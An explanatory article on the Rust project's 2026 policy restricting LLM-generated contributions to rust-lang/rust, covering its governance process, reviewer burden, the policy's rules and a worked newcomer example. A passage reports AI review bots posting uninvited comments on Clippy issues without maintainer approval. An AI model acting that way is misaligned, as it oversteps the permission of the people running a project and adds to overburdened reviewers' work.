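# The Rust project's debate over AI-generated contributions to rust-lang/rust

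## What is the Rust project, and how does it make decisions?

Rust is an open-source programming language that hundreds of people around the world develop in public. On 5 August 2026, the Rust project announced on its Inside Rust Blog that five of its teams (compiler, libs, types, rustdoc and bootstrap) had adopted a policy on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that generate text and code. The policy restricts, but does not entirely ban, AI-generated contributions to rust-lang/rust, the repository that holds the Rust compiler and standard library. Jynn Nelson, who wrote the original text, stressed in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026) that the rules are not an official Rust position on LLMs and do not apply everywhere in the project.

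### The repository and the idea of soundness

The Rust Project writes in its published goals that people generally start using Rust for foundational software because the demands on speed or reliability make it an obvious choice. Many then also use it for scripting, web services and graphical applications. All of these programs depend on the code in rust-lang/rust, which includes the compiler and the standard library. The compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run, and the standard library supplies ready-made parts such as lists, text handling and file access. The repository also holds rustdoc, which generates documentation from source code; the bootstrap system, which builds the compiler; and a good deal of testing infrastructure.

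A mistake in an ordinary application harms its users, but a mistake in the compiler can put faults into other programs, even when their source code is correct. Programmers may then be unable to find the cause by reading their own code. The project releases a new version every six weeks, so errors that the tests miss soon reach everyone who upgrades.

The errors that Rust developers fear most are failures of soundness. Soundness is the guarantee that safe Rust code cannot cause undefined behaviour, on which the language sets no limits: the program may crash, corrupt its own memory or carry on with wrong data. "Safe" code means everything outside the blocks that a programmer has marked with the keyword `unsafe`, where the programmer takes over part of the checking. Four lines are enough for an example:

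```
let mut scores = vec![10, 20, 30];
let first = &scores[0];
scores.push(40);
println!("{first}");
```

The code creates a list, keeps a reference, `first`, to its first element, appends a number and prints the element through the reference. If the list has no spare room, appending moves it to a larger block of memory and frees the old one, leaving `first` pointing at freed memory. A C++ compiler accepts the equivalent program, which may print garbage. The Rust compiler rejects this code. If a compiler bug let it through, the programmer would get no warning and Rust would be unsound. A faulty `push` in the standard library could cause the same kind of memory error, since the library's lists use `unsafe` code internally.

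According to the Rust Project's guide for compiler developers, almost all of the compiler affects soundness, and the parts most dangerous for reviewers are those "where wrong code does not look wrong". The Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy* says, for example, that changes to the trait system, which governs what operations a type supports, strongly affect soundness, while changes to the tool that checks documentation for broken links have almost no effect on it. The policy also acknowledges that soundness is hard to test. A test can confirm that the compiler rejects a particular bad program, but no test suite contains every bad program that somebody might write.

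### From pull request to merge

Anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request on GitHub, the website that hosts the repository. A pull request shows the lines its author wants to add or remove, with a description and a comment thread, and a bot assigns a reviewer. The LLM policy began as a pull request titled *Add an LLM policy for rust-lang/rust* (jyn514, 2026), which Nelson opened under that handle in rust-forge, the repository for the project's internal rules and procedures. The bot picked one reviewer at random from four candidates and posted a notice to expect a review, or a handover to somebody else, within two weeks.

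Reviewers are often volunteers, and they do not always know the code they are reviewing. The Rust Project warns standard library maintainers that automatic assignment will send them pull requests in many unfamiliar areas, and encourages them to pass a pull request on if they are not the best person to judge it. Reviewers request changes in the thread, and the author revises. To approve the result, the reviewer posts a comment containing "r+", and another bot, bors, then runs the tests and merges the change. Only some members can use r+, and the project asks them not to use it on code they are unsure of.

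One reviewer's approval, known as an r+, settles most small matters. Under the Rust Project's *Proposals, Approvals and Stabilization*, the compiler team's rulebook, it is enough for a new warning or for an option that only compiler developers will use. Stabilization, the step at which a feature leaves its experimental stage and users may start to rely on it, needs more. For a language feature, the Rust Project's instructions to contributors say that the author writes a report, waits for the immediate comments to die down and asks for a place on the language team's agenda. The whole team must then approve. The pull request itself serves as the proposal for a stabilization, so the approval process can begin there. Some other changes require a separate written proposal. Under the compiler team's rules, a contribution that arrives without a required proposal should be closed or marked as blocked,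 and its author asked to make the proposal first.

When Nelson wrote the August announcement, rust-lang/rust had 1,281 open pull requests. For years, more people had wanted to write code for the project than were willing to review it.

A separate moderation team enforces the code of conduct and can close discussions that get out of hand. The team is unusually independent because the project's leadership cannot abolish it or change its responsibilities without its agreement.

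Most discussion happens on GitHub, the chat service Zulip, and the internals forum. GitHub threads deal with particular changes. Teams talk daily on Zulip, and the compiler team asks people to keep technical discussion there so that its GitHub issues stay short and procedural. The internals forum is open to anyone interested in Rust's development. The Rust Project's *The feature lifecycle* directs people there to work out the design of new library features, and users discussed the finished LLM policy there in a thread titled *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*. Some Zulip channels are open only to project members, so much of the early argument about LLMs was never public. More than 3,000 messages about LLMs had been posted on Zulip before Nelson opened the pull request. When a reader pointed out that its links led to private channels, Nelson replied that the text was meant more for project members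 than for the broader community.

### Teams, approvals and objections

Some open-source projects have a "benevolent dictator", typically the founder, who has the last word. Rust has none, and Nelson says this is why nobody could simply ban LLMs or welcome them. Instead, each team makes the decisions in its own area, such as the compiler or the standard library. Every team belongs under at least one of seven top-level teams: compiler, dev tools, infrastructure, language, library, moderation, and Launching Pad, a temporary home for teams without a parent yet. The language team, which decides what the Rust language should contain, did not ratify the LLM policy, so proposals addressed to it fall outside the policy even when they appear in rust-lang/rust.

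For significant changes, the project uses a request for comments (RFC), a design document that its author submits as a pull request to a dedicated repository. The Rust developer Nick Cameron writes in *We need to talk about RFCs* that the RFC's author revises the document as discussion goes on, the responsible team accepts or rejects it and may require changes, and interested community members give feedback or just follow the discussion.

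A team approves an RFC through a final comment period, or FCP. Rust developers use the name for the whole procedure, though strictly it means only the ten-day wait at the end. A team member starts the procedure by leaving a comment for a bot, which posts a checkbox for each person whose approval counts. The wait begins once all but two have ticked their boxes and no formal objection remains. If nobody raises a new objection during the wait, the decision is final.

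The compiler team's rules require sign-off from a designated group of its members, followed by the ten-day wait, but don't specify how many must sign off. The Rust Project's *Leadership Council*, the charter of the body that handles matters affecting the whole project, requires approval from all but two of the Council's representatives, no outstanding objections and at least ten days for feedback, a procedure modelled on the one for RFCs. The charter allows for two missing approvals because volunteers sometimes go missing for a while and work has to go on. A forum post in *Fortifying the process against feature bloat* describes the same all-but-two threshold for the language team. *rfcbot rs*, the manual for an early version of the bot, describes a stricter rule under which every reviewer had to sign off before a one-week wait.

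For the LLM policy, participants applied the threshold to each team separately. Clar Fon, a contributor who posts as clarfonthey, kept a tally in the pull request, first posted on 24 May 2026. It lists 13 people for the compiler team, nine for rustdoc and five each for types and libs. Two people are on both the compiler and types lists, so the 32 checkboxes represent 30 people. Bootstrap, the fifth team, has no separate list. The compiler team needed 11 approvals, rustdoc seven, and types and libs three each. By that count, rustdoc had approved unanimously, compiler and types had exactly enough approvals, and libs was one short. Nelson later wrote of "nightmare" approval requirements involving 30 people.

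Any member of an approving team can register a concern, a formal objection that blocks the decision until somebody resolves it, even if every member has ticked their approval. A concern raised during the ten days stops the countdown. Usually the person who raised it withdraws it, either because the text has changed or because they no longer want to block the decision. The language team's rules, set out in the Rust Project's *FCP decisions* and revised in April 2026, add a way to overcome a lone objection. Another participant may write up the concern and propose a resolution to the team, and a member who wants to block that resolution must find a colleague to second the objection. These rules bind only the language team. The Leadership Council deliberately has no compulsory way to break a deadlock.

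Nelson calls the whole system consensus, but most of it is closer to what the Council's charter calls consent. Under the charter, consensus requires team members to prefer a proposal over all others, while consent requires them only to review it and leaves them free to object. Members disagree deeply about AI-generated contributions, but they could approve the LLM policy without liking it. Nelson describes the result as one "that everyone kinda dislikes".

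The compiler team handles most internal changes through a lighter process called a major change proposal, or MCP. The proposer opens an issue describing the plan, and another team member seconds it. The proposal passes after ten days if no concerns are outstanding. If people disagree about whether a concern still stands, the team's leads decide. Amendments to the LLM policy also use the MCP process. Adding or cancelling a rule requires two approvals and no concerns from each team that ratified the policy.

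That is far fewer than 30 checkboxes, but it may not be easy. In June tmandry, a compiler team member, objected in the pull request that someone on such a large team will almost always raise a concern about a controversial subject, and that the rule would favour inaction. Clar Fon answered that the compiler and the standard library are too closely connected for their teams to set separate review standards. The adopted text keeps the requirement but lets the Leadership Council change it if it proves unworkable.

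The Council consists of one representative from each top-level team, each serving a one-year term. It handles work that no team owns and delegates most of it to existing or new teams. It can also state the official position of the project as a whole, but under its charter, it should "almost never make decisions that go against the wishes of any given team". The LLM policy did not come from the Council, but the Council can dissolve it if there is evidence that the policy is doing active harm. In August, the Council was considering a sub-team to take charge of LLM policy.

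### Timeline of the debate

- **February 2026:** Project members gathered their colleagues' views on AI.
- **17 April:** Nelson opened the draft policy as pull request 1040 in rust-forge, after more than a month of failed attempts to agree on rules for the whole project.
- **4 May:** clarfonthey (2026), in *Project-wide LLM policy*, put forward a separate RFC that would cover every repository.
- **Mid-May:** The teams' approval process was under way when the pull request drew a crowd from outside. On 15 May Drew DeVault (2026), in *Add an LLM policy for rust-lang/rust*, reproduced its list of forbidden topics on a personal website. Two days later Josh Triplett of the libs team registered a new concern in the thread that jyn514 (2026) had opened.
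- **23–24 May:** The project locked the thread as "too heated", and Nelson unlocked it the next day.
- **June:** Triplett, Nelson and others were still working to resolve the remaining concerns.
- **5 August:** Nelson announced the adopted policy.

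## What trouble were AI-generated contributions causing?

Most of the evidence comes from the people who handled the contributions. On 6 February 2026 the Rust project opened a shared document where members, contributors and people seriously intending to contribute could describe their experience of AI. Around 27 February Niko Matsakis, a co-lead of the language team, arranged quotations from it by theme in *Diverse perspectives on AI from Rust contributors and maintainers*. The project published the original entries alongside his summary.

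About 35 people signed entries, in a project of hundreds. They chose to take part, and nobody counted how many held each view, so the document shows what problems reviewers ran into but not how common those problems were. Some opinions are probably missing, since several people told Matsakis that they were reluctant to discuss their use of AI in public, and others said privately that pressure from their employers made them reluctant to criticise AI. It is also unclear whether many of the comments concern Rust's own repositories or programming in general. Matsakis, who summarised the entries, would like the project to embrace AI, but readers can check his summary against them.

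In August, Nelson announced the policy and named three problems, all of which had already appeared in the February entries. Polish is no longer evidence that a contributor put in effort or understood the work. Code that is easy to generate worsens an existing shortage of reviewers. Some contributors also pass reviewers' questions to an LLM and paste back its answers.

### Polished code from authors who do not understand it

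A detailed, well-tested pull request used to be good evidence that its author had spent time on a problem and understood it. Nelson says this is why reviewers disliked closing pull requests, expected to revise the design with the author as new facts came up, and saw the author as a possible colleague worth mentoring. With an LLM, people can submit equally polished work without understanding it or planning to keep contributing. An autonomous agent can submit it with no person for the reviewer to talk to.

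AI-generated contributions harm mentoring most. Ralf Jung explained in the February document that reviewers put so much time into newcomers' code partly because some newcomers later become project members and reviewers. lcnr, a member of the compiler and types teams, wrote that nearly all the ways reviewers detect effort fail with LLMs, so review and mentoring time goes to the wrong people. Zalathar, of the compiler and bootstrap teams, added that most people who submit LLM-generated code conceal how they produced it. This also hurts honest newcomers, because reviewers can no longer assume good faith.

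Readers can also be suspicious of work that took effort. In March a project member published a blog post based on many hours of work by several people, and readers noticed that an LLM had helped write it. Some assumed the whole post was slop, the participants' word for careless AI output, and did not read it. A contributor called yaahc described this in the discussion of *Add be present contribution policy* (traviscross, 2026), an RFC by TC, who posts as traviscross and is a member of the language team and the Leadership Council. yaahc thought the readers had misjudged this post but could not blame them, because checking whether a text is slop takes far longer than generating it.

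Code that looks right but is wrong takes even more time to review. scottmcm, a member of the compiler and language teams who also reviews library code, reported seeing far too many pull requests that claim to fix a problem but don't, and thought most of them came from AI and would not otherwise have existed. To reject one, a reviewer has to understand the bug, follow the proposed fix and work out why it fails. Benno Lossin, who works on Rust support in the Linux kernel, found that AI output had become worse to deal with as it improved over the preceding two or three months. Lossin used to be able to dismiss it at a glance, but now had to look for subtle mistakes.

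Some newcomers tried to change the most delicate parts of the compiler. Nelson mentions people whose first pull request added a risky optimization to MIR, the simplified form into which the compiler translates a program before it generates machine code. scottmcm explained in February that Rust's type checker catches many mistakes in ordinary programs but cannot tell whether an optimization preserves the meaning of the program being compiled, so a wrong one can pass unnoticed. Nelson also cites pull request descriptions that gave `git diff --check` as verification, although that command only looks for stray whitespace and leftover merge markers and does not test the code.

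The February complaints about quality concern models from early 2026 and before, and TC argued at the time that the best models had recently become good enough for serious work. Better models would presumably make fewer incorrect fixes, but reviewers would not know whether the author understood the change, which was still Nelson's first complaint in August.

### More code for the same reviewers

The shortage of reviewers began before LLMs. Nethercote (2024), in *Code review in the Rust compiler*, counted 15 members of the compiler team and another 28 regular contributors who could approve compiler changes. In practice they review only code they know well, which leaves far fewer people able to judge any particular pull request. The compiler team once announced an experiment to cut review times to about ten days, because contributors sometimes waited weeks for a response. It attributed the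 delays partly to lost notifications and variation in reviewers' free time.

LLMs speed up writing code but not reviewing it. Nelson argues that catching bugs is the smaller part of a reviewer's work, and that most of it is deciding whether the change is a good idea, whether the approach is sound, and how the code will have to develop later. An author who sends many generated pull requests may sincerely believe that they help, but a reviewer has to make all those decisions for each one. The 1,281 pull requests open in August were therefore waiting for reviewers' decisions, and more code could only add to the backlog.

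People who like AI also described review as the bottleneck. marcoieni, of the infrastructure team, uses AI to write and review code and reported large productivity gains, but wrote in the February document that humans had more pull requests and issues to check because writing them had become easier. scottmcm, who finds AI useful for searching documentation, called the lack of review capacity the greatest threat to the project. The Rust Project's *Writing LLM-created code*, the guidance that now accompanies the policy, gives the main risks as "overwhelming volume and lack of understanding".

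David Wood, a co-lead of the compiler team who posts as davidtwco, wrote that the extra work falls disproportionately on reviewers and moderators, who were already overworked. Jieyou Xu, who reviews compiler changes and moderates, warned that a reviewer who burns out does not come back. On 20 February Xu added that the volume of entirely AI-generated contributions had become a real drain, especially since the arrival of tools such as OpenClaw, which lets AI agents act on a user's behalf.

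### Pasted answers and unusable bug reports

Reviewers ask questions to find out why an author chose one design over another. If the author gives the question to an LLM and pastes its reply, the reviewer gets an explanation, perhaps a convincing one, that nobody had in mind when the code was written. Nelson called this a waste of everyone's time, since a reviewer who wanted an LLM's opinion could ask for it directly. Jung pointed out that the reviewer is then in effect programming with an AI agent through a terrible interface. Xu named this practice as the biggest single contributor to possible burnout.

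Unmarked AI text can also give a wrong impression of the person who posted it. Boxy, another contributor whom Matsakis quotes, observed that a generated description may make a contributor seem to have misunderstood something they understand, or may hurt the reader with its tone. A reviewer who knows that an LLM wrote the text can read it differently. apiraino, a moderator, had seen people use LLMs in good faith to translate into English and end up with something that looked like slop. Xu would rather they wrote in their own language, so that maintainers could at least consult the original.

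AI-written bug reports caused similar trouble. To fix a bug, a developer must first reproduce it, which requires the code or input that triggers it, the command that was run and the exact error message. Xu complained of long reports that lacked this information and added wrong analysis, which maintainers had to check in case some of it was right. Xu proposed banning all AI assistance for bug reports.

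Jubilee Young, a compiler team member, described issue 151868 in rust-lang/rust as a detailed example in the February document. The reporter had built a program with Bazel, a build system the Rust project does not directly support, and had left out the configuration Bazel needs. The report contained an LLM's analysis of the compiler's output instead of the output itself, and the analysis was so condensed that nobody could work out the original problem from it. The report also notified several uninvolved people. Young noted that even very short reports usually include the command and a relevant line of the error, from which developers can often guess the rest.

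Young told the reporter what was missing, and a few others commented too. The reporter berated them for not using an LLM to reproduce the problem, which would supposedly have taken 30 seconds. When a moderator stepped in, the reporter opened a second issue, number 152150, and boasted of having fixed the bug in a private copy of the compiler. The reporter did not mention a regression test, which would show if the bug returned. A moderator then had to act.

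This is only Young's account, and people were rude in bug trackers long before LLMs. The problem specific to the LLM was that its summary replaced the evidence. Even if the bug was real, the project gained nothing from the report, although several people had spent time on it. Young did not consider the case unusual and wrote that people who rely on LLMs often become defensive when asked where their information came from.

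By April, AI bots were also posting uninvited reviews on pull requests. In the Rust Project's review thread on the draft policy, kennytm doubted that contributors would bring their own AI reviewers into a public discussion. Others replied that this was already happening. Anyone could ask GitHub's Copilot to review a pull request, some people's settings made it do so automatically, and the Rust project could not switch this off for a single repository. apiraino called it rude to trigger such a review without asking, and the infrastructure team was discussing the setting with GitHub.

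Later that month a participant linked to a bot that had commented unprompted on an issue for Clippy, Rust's tool for suggesting improvements to code. Another participant counted the same bot on at least six Clippy issues. On that participant's own issue, the bot had offered a fix for a specific case they had already worked around, which pulled the discussion away from the general problem. kennytm replied that the code of conduct already allowed moderators to treat these comments as spam. The adopted policy bans review bots that post without a maintainer's approval.

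### The rules before the policy

The project already had some rules against this. By July 2025, Jieyou Xu had proposed one for the compiler team, in *Policy: Empower reviewers to reject burdensome PRs*, because of frequent contributions produced wholly or partly by generative AI. The link to the Zulip discussion still carries an earlier title about rejecting low-effort AI-generated pull requests. The team's text covers burdensome pull requests from any source, since people had also written them without AI.

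The Rust Project's *Proposal*, a working draft, lists three main warning signs: needlessly long descriptions or replies, code that contradicts itself or does not do what its author claims, and a clear misunderstanding of the code or the purpose of the change. Contributors may be unsure of their work, but they should say so. A reviewer who sees these signs may ask for a revision, cut the description or close the pull request, without having to defend the decision at length. Xu said in February that there were already too many such pull requests for reviewers to kindly explain each closure. Library maintainers sometimes cited the rule as well.

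The moderation team had a separate spam policy. In the motivation for the project-wide RFC, Clar Fon describes it as a stopgap for rust-lang/rust under which moderators swiftly reject slop and ban repeat offenders. Fon thought the policy was popular and effective enough to extend to the whole organisation.

Both rules gave reviewers and moderators a way to respond but gave authors little guidance on what to do before submitting. Neither required authors to disclose LLM use. The compiler team's rule let each reviewer choose how to respond, so two people could treat the same pull request differently. Nelson writes that enforcement was inconsistent and that in practice anything was allowed unless it was obviously horrible. The compiler team's proposal was in a public GitHub issue and the spam policy was in the moderation team's repository, so Nelson's claim that the rules were not published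 anywhere is a little too strong, but a newcomer had little reason to look in either place. The contributors' etiquette page told people to start small, understand every part of their work and check it, but did not mention LLMs.

A newcomer could therefore use an LLM, believing in good faith that this was allowed, and have the pull request closed for reasons nobody had explained. The moderators could not easily help, because they discussed these cases in dedicated channels. Nelson thought this went against the project's aim of being open and welcoming, and gave it as a reason for writing the rules down.

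Moderators also needed a firmer basis for serious penalties. When TC withdrew his "be present" RFC in May, he argued that some guesswork is tolerable when the worst outcome is a closed pull request, but not when somebody may be banned. He did not believe moderators could enforce the proposal fairly and consistently enough to ban people under it.

### How large was the problem?

In the only known count, Matsakis found in March that moderators were acting on about two to four pull requests a week. Given how people talked, TC had expected more, and the difference caused some friction in the RFC discussion. TC called the flow an unrelenting drip. Matsakis called it a steady stream that was real and caused burnout, but was probably a smaller share of the project's activity than it felt like. He made the count to see which steps moderators could automate, not to test whether reviewers were exaggerating.

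The figure understates the work involved. It leaves out bug reports, so issue 151868 would not appear in it, and it cannot include all the plausible but wrong pull requests that reviewers dealt with themselves. apiraino also listed the time members spent reporting suspicious contributions, discussing them internally, answering appeals by email and corresponding with GitHub. Matsakis suspected that some of the effort was avoidable, because people were working hard to detect AI use that contributors might simply disclose if a rule required it.

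Nobody can say how many contributions before August involved an LLM, since contributors did not have to disclose it. The backlog does not show how much LLMs added, because it includes pull requests that people wrote entirely by hand and Nelson gave no earlier total for comparison. Adam Harvey, who works on crates.io, the public registry of Rust packages, reported in February that people had been publishing packages much faster over the previous six to nine months. Harvey suspected LLMs were the cause but could not prove it, and rust-lang/rust's reviewers do not review packages on crates.io.

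The reviewers' stories are also a biased sample. Jayan Sunil, who helps sort incoming issues, noted that people notice AI mostly when somebody has used it badly. Xu agreed that a reviewer should not be able to detect responsible use at all, because the author will already have fixed the problems. The complaints are good evidence that careless contributions burdened reviewers, but not of what proportion of AI-assisted contributions were careless.

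### What enthusiasts and opponents agreed on

Despite this uncertainty, people at both ends of the argument described the trouble in similar terms. Matsakis found general agreement that maintainers were overburdened, that effort no longer showed commitment, and that pointing an AI agent at the code and asking for a change produces bad results. People also agreed that contributors must understand what they submit and be able to defend it, and that reviewers should be free to reject poor work without a long justification. Even people who liked AI for programming found AI-written descriptions and bug reports a waste of reviewers' time.

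Leadership Council member kobzol, who uses an AI agent for tedious programming, found it incredibly annoying to deal with people who pass on an LLM's output unread. Turbo87, who works on crates.io and has used agents since mid-2025, wrote that AI multiplies whatever a person already produces, including garbage. TC thought much of the frustration came from people who used the tools without adding enough understanding or work of their own, since maintainers could use the same tools themselves.

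Turning this agreement into a test that reviewers could apply was harder. TC's RFC would have required contributors to understand and carefully check their work. steffahn, a moderator, objected that people could easily read this as permission to submit anything an AI had generated, provided they had looked it over. Another member predicted that some would read the output, see that it looked like Rust, and consider it checked. A third member reported that a list of prohibitions drawn from TC's proposal covered only about half of the trouble. In some of the remaining cases, contributors had checked their code, understood it and could explain it, but using an LLM had led them away from the problem they set out to solve.

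## What does the policy allow, restrict and forbid?

Contributors to rust-lang/rust may freely consult an LLM in private, but they may publish little of what it writes. The main exception is code, which an experimental provision lets them submit under five conditions. The policy took this form by 5 August 2026, and the Rust Project had announced no amendment by late November. The guide for compiler developers, a file of instructions for AI agents and a pull request template help people apply the policy. In places, these documents are stricter than the policy itself, which Nelson describes as the canonical text.

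### Which contributions the policy covers

The policy covers work in rust-lang/rust that belongs to the five teams that ratified it or to their subteams. It exempts code that other repositories maintain and that rust-lang/rust includes as subtrees (copies of another repository's files) or submodules (links to a particular version of another repository). It also exempts the packages the compiler takes from crates.io.

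The Rust Project's *Agent instructions* tell coding agents working in the repository to check who owns a tool before changing it, and list Cargo, Clippy, rustfmt, Miri and rust-analyzer as tools that need this check. If a user reports a bug in Cargo, for example, the agent must send the user to Cargo's own repository, where the rules may be quite different. rust-analyzer, which supplies code editors with completions and error messages, has its own *AI POLICY*. It allows contributors to use AI and asks them to disclose it, though it too expects people to write their own comments. Somebody who edits two folders of the same download may therefore have to follow two sets of rules.

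The policy exempts the language team's proposals, tracking issues and stabilization reports, as well as the documentation of the language itself and the style guide. It can also apply to only part of a change. For example, it does not stop a contributor who adds a new compiler warning from asking an LLM to name it, but the contributor must write the user-facing message themselves.

### The line between checking and creating

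The policy's guiding rule is that people may use LLMs to "answer questions, analyze, distill, refine, check, suggest, review", but not to create. The policy treats anything an LLM generated as "originally created by an LLM", however much a person edits it afterwards.

The policy allows a contributor to draft a paragraph of documentation, ask an LLM to criticise it and revise it by hand, but bans a paragraph that the LLM drafted and the contributor mostly rewrote. This applies even if the two paragraphs end up nearly identical. The Rust Project's reason is that a text's origin sets its style, which is then very hard to change. That is less convincing when somebody has rewritten the text thoroughly, but the rule spares reviewers from having to decide how much editing would be enough.

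"Refine" is the least clear word in the guiding sentence, since an LLM that refines a paragraph may replace most of its words. The policy does not define where refining ends. The Rust Project's guide for compiler developers does specify that an LLM may privately review an author's statement disclosing LLM use but must not draft or rewrite it. In other doubtful cases, the policy directs people to ask, with the presumption that using an LLM for oneself is probably fine and showing its output to someone who did not ask for it is probably banned. Anyone who bases a decision affecting others on LLM output must disclose that.

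Trivial changes are exempt from the ban on creating with an LLM. A change is trivial if there is no other way to write it, or if the alternatives are nearly identical. Examples include correcting a typo, swapping a word for a synonym, and filling in a type signature that a trait already determines. The idea comes partly from copyright law, which does not protect work below a certain threshold of originality. The author must still disclose that an LLM made the change.

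The policy treats code that an editor completes as the programmer types like a chatbot's output, so a contributor who submits a whole function completed this way has submitted LLM-created code. This rule assumes that most completions are trivial. In the official discussion thread, *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, a user with repetitive strain injury in both wrists asked about completion tools and about speech-to-text software that uses an LLM to correct misheard words. A respondent would allow speech-to-text without disclosure, although the policy does not mention it, and thought that requiring disclosure for trivial completions was probably "overboard". Another user pointed out that GitHub Copilot's completions range from typo fixes to edits across several functions.

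### Private use, banned use and disclosed use

The policy lets contributors use AI in any way without disclosing it, as long as only they see the output. They may ask an AI how a piece of the compiler works, or have it summarize a long issue thread, review code or prose, or build a tool for their personal use. They may also ask for several solutions to a bug, learn from them and write their own from scratch. Posting the thread summary for others to read would break the rules.

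The policy also treats some publicly visible pull requests as private. Developers sometimes open a pull request only to run the project's testing services, such as crater, which tries a modified compiler on a large collection of public Rust code, or perf, which measures speed. An LLM may write such a change if the developer clearly marks it as an experiment that nobody should review. The policy recommends disclosing the LLM's use so that nobody unknowingly builds on the draft, and requires disclosure once the developer removes the marking.

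The broadest ban is on LLM-created comments, which include bug reports, pull request descriptions, and audio or video that an LLM scripted. A person may quote an LLM if the quotation is clearly marked and the rest of the comment makes sense without it. These rules would forbid a bug report like issue 151868, which gave an LLM's analysis instead of the compiler's output.

LLMs must not write documentation either, including the longer comments inside source code. The ban covers safety comments, in which a programmer explains why a piece of `unsafe` code is correct, and diagnostics, which are the errors and warnings the compiler shows to users. If the change meets the experiment's conditions, an LLM may help with the code that controls when a diagnostic appears, but a person must write its text.

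The policy also prevents LLMs from taking over decisions. A team may let people merge some changes without review, or it may require at least one person to review them, but it may not accept an LLM's review as a substitute. A team also may not write a procedure that only someone with an LLM can follow. Documentation for AI agents may summarise the project's existing documentation for people but must not add to it, so that contributors who avoid LLMs don't miss anything.

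Besides trivial changes, people may use an LLM for three other purposes if they disclose it:

- **Translation:** The policy discourages contributors from posting only a machine translation, because it can introduce misunderstandings that a reader cannot trace. Posting the original alongside it is always acceptable. Nelson adds that people may simply write in their own language.
- **Finding bugs:** The person who reports the bug must have verified it personally. The same applies to reviewers who use an LLM to look for flaws in a pull request.
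- **Review bots:** A maintainer must approve each bot once. It needs its own account, clearly marked as an LLM, which individual users can block. Authors may ignore its comments until a human reviewer endorses them.

*Reviewing with LLMs*, the Rust compiler guide's section for reviewers, warns that LLMs sometimes prefer LLM-generated output, particularly from the same model. It therefore advises against relying on the model that wrote a change as its only reviewer. Where possible, it recommends using an LLM to set up an ordinary checking tool, which costs less to run and which people who avoid LLMs can also use.

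### Five conditions for LLM-created code

The first draft of the policy banned AI-written code, and the experiment came out of the negotiations. A nontrivial change created by an LLM must be "pre-arranged, non-critical, high-quality, well-tested, and well-reviewed", and its author must disclose the LLM's part in it. The policy defines each of these terms.

A change is pre-arranged if a reviewer has agreed in advance to review an LLM-created pull request. A newcomer must have talked to the specific person who will review it. Authors may start work without a reviewer, but should not open the pull request until they have one. Nobody has to volunteer as a reviewer. The compiler team already had a similar aim for its largest changes, and the experiment extends it to much smaller ones. The goals listed in the Rust Project's *Major Change Proposals* include ensuring that each change has a willing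 reviewer and that sweeping pull requests do not arrive "out of nowhere".

A change is "non-critical" if it is extremely unlikely to make Rust less sound. The policy's examples of "probably ok" are changes to linkchecker, to tidy, which checks the repository's formatting and house rules, and to `x setup`, which prepares a developer's copy of the repository. Changes to the trait system, to the construction of MIR or to the query system, which computes and stores the compiler's intermediate results, are "probably not ok". Reviewers must use their judgement for everything in between, and the compiler guide suggests that they exclude the parts of the compiler where mistakes are hard to see. The guide also notes that much of rust-lang/rust, such as the standard library, is not compiler code. That cannot mean that all library code is safe to generate, because some of it is `unsafe`.

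High quality means at least the standard the project expects of handwritten code. The standard for tests is higher, on the grounds that LLMs make tests easier to write. The author must cover every unusual case they or the reviewer can think of. If the affected code has no test suite, the author must write one, even if that is difficult, or close the pull request.

For a change to be well-reviewed, both author and reviewer must commit to understanding it fully. The author must also review the code personally before posting it and after every later change. This condition limits how much the experiment can ease the shortage of reviewers. An LLM may save the author some typing, but the reviewer still has as much work and may have more tests to read.

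The other bans still apply to an LLM-created change that meets all five conditions. The contributor must write its documentation, safety comments and pull request description by hand.

The non-critical condition has two exceptions. Members of the rust-lang organisation on GitHub may submit LLM-created code that affects soundness, although the policy strongly discourages it. The guide, unlike the policy, also requires the member to have experience in that part of the code. If the author is not a member with that experience, the reviewer must close the pull request or have the author redo it without an LLM. Pull requests that predate the policy are also exempt, but only from this condition.

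Reviewers label each LLM-created pull request `ai-assisted`, and it then appears in a private Zulip channel open to all members of the organisation. Members may use the channel to discuss whether a pull request follows the rules, but not its technical design or how much effort its author made. The project hopes to learn from the channel whether the experiment is working, and in particular whether people do useful things with LLMs, learn from the work and come back to contribute again.

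### A newcomer fixes an internal tool

Suppose a newcomer, Dana, notices that linkchecker reports a valid link as broken, and wants an LLM to write the fix. Linkchecker is an internal tool in rust-lang/rust, so the policy applies. Dana can ask the LLM how the tool works without telling anyone. If the LLM had found the bug instead, she would have to confirm it herself and disclose the LLM's role when she reported it.

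She should then check whether the bug already has an issue and, if so, how the project has labelled it. The Rust Project advises authors not to use an LLM on issues labelled `E-easy`, which are there for people to practise on. For `E-mentor` issues she should ask first, because the mentor may not want to work with generated code.

If there is no such label, Dana needs a reviewer, and the guide directs her to a Zulip channel called #llm-mentoring. Her first message there should describe her relevant experience and the problem she wants to solve, and may include her ideas for solving it and testing the solution. The three sets of rules differ on when she must have a reviewer. The policy would let her start coding before she has one, but the guide tells her to find one "before anything else". The Rust Project's instructions for agents forbid an agent to edit any file intended for submission,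 even a test, until she has named the person who agreed to review the change.

Once a reviewer agrees, Dana gives the agent their name. Before writing a fix, the agent must find or write a test for the bug and run it to see it fail, which confirms that the test detects the bug. If writing the test would require restructuring linkchecker's code, the agent must stop and ask Dana. Next, the agent must state what the affected code controls and whether the change could affect soundness. A mistake in linkchecker might let a broken link through but would not change how Rust compiles programs, so the agent may write the fix and rerun the test.

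Dana then reads all the changed lines, not just her conversation with the agent. The guide suggests she ask herself what caused the bug, whether there were other ways to fix it, which behaviour stays the same and what she is unsure about. It recommends having a different model look for faults before she publishes anything. If Dana is still unsure, she can say so, since the project would rather help her than work out later where she guessed wrong.

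Dana writes the commit messages and the description herself. The Rust Project's pull request template has two boxes, one for authors who did not use an LLM to create the change and one for those who did and have explained how. She ticks the second, and her explanation should cover the extent and purpose of the LLM's work, for example that she traced the bug herself and the LLM wrote the fix and the test. Naming the product that generated the code would not be enough, because reviewers care less about which model she used than about whether it came up with the idea.

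Dana also has to name her reviewer with the command `r?`. This step is easy to miss because, according to the template, a reviewer will be assigned automatically, as happens with ordinary pull requests. If she skips it, her change enters the normal queue, and whoever receives it may close it. Once named, her reviewer adds the `ai-assisted` label, checks that the change avoids the banned areas and reviews it. Dana must answer any questions in her own words.

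Now suppose the bug is in the trait system instead. The compiler rejects a valid program because it wrongly concludes that a type does not support some operation. The fix may be only a few lines long, but a mistake in it could make Rust unsound. Dana, who is not a member of the organisation, would not be allowed to submit an LLM-created fix, even with a willing reviewer and thorough tests.

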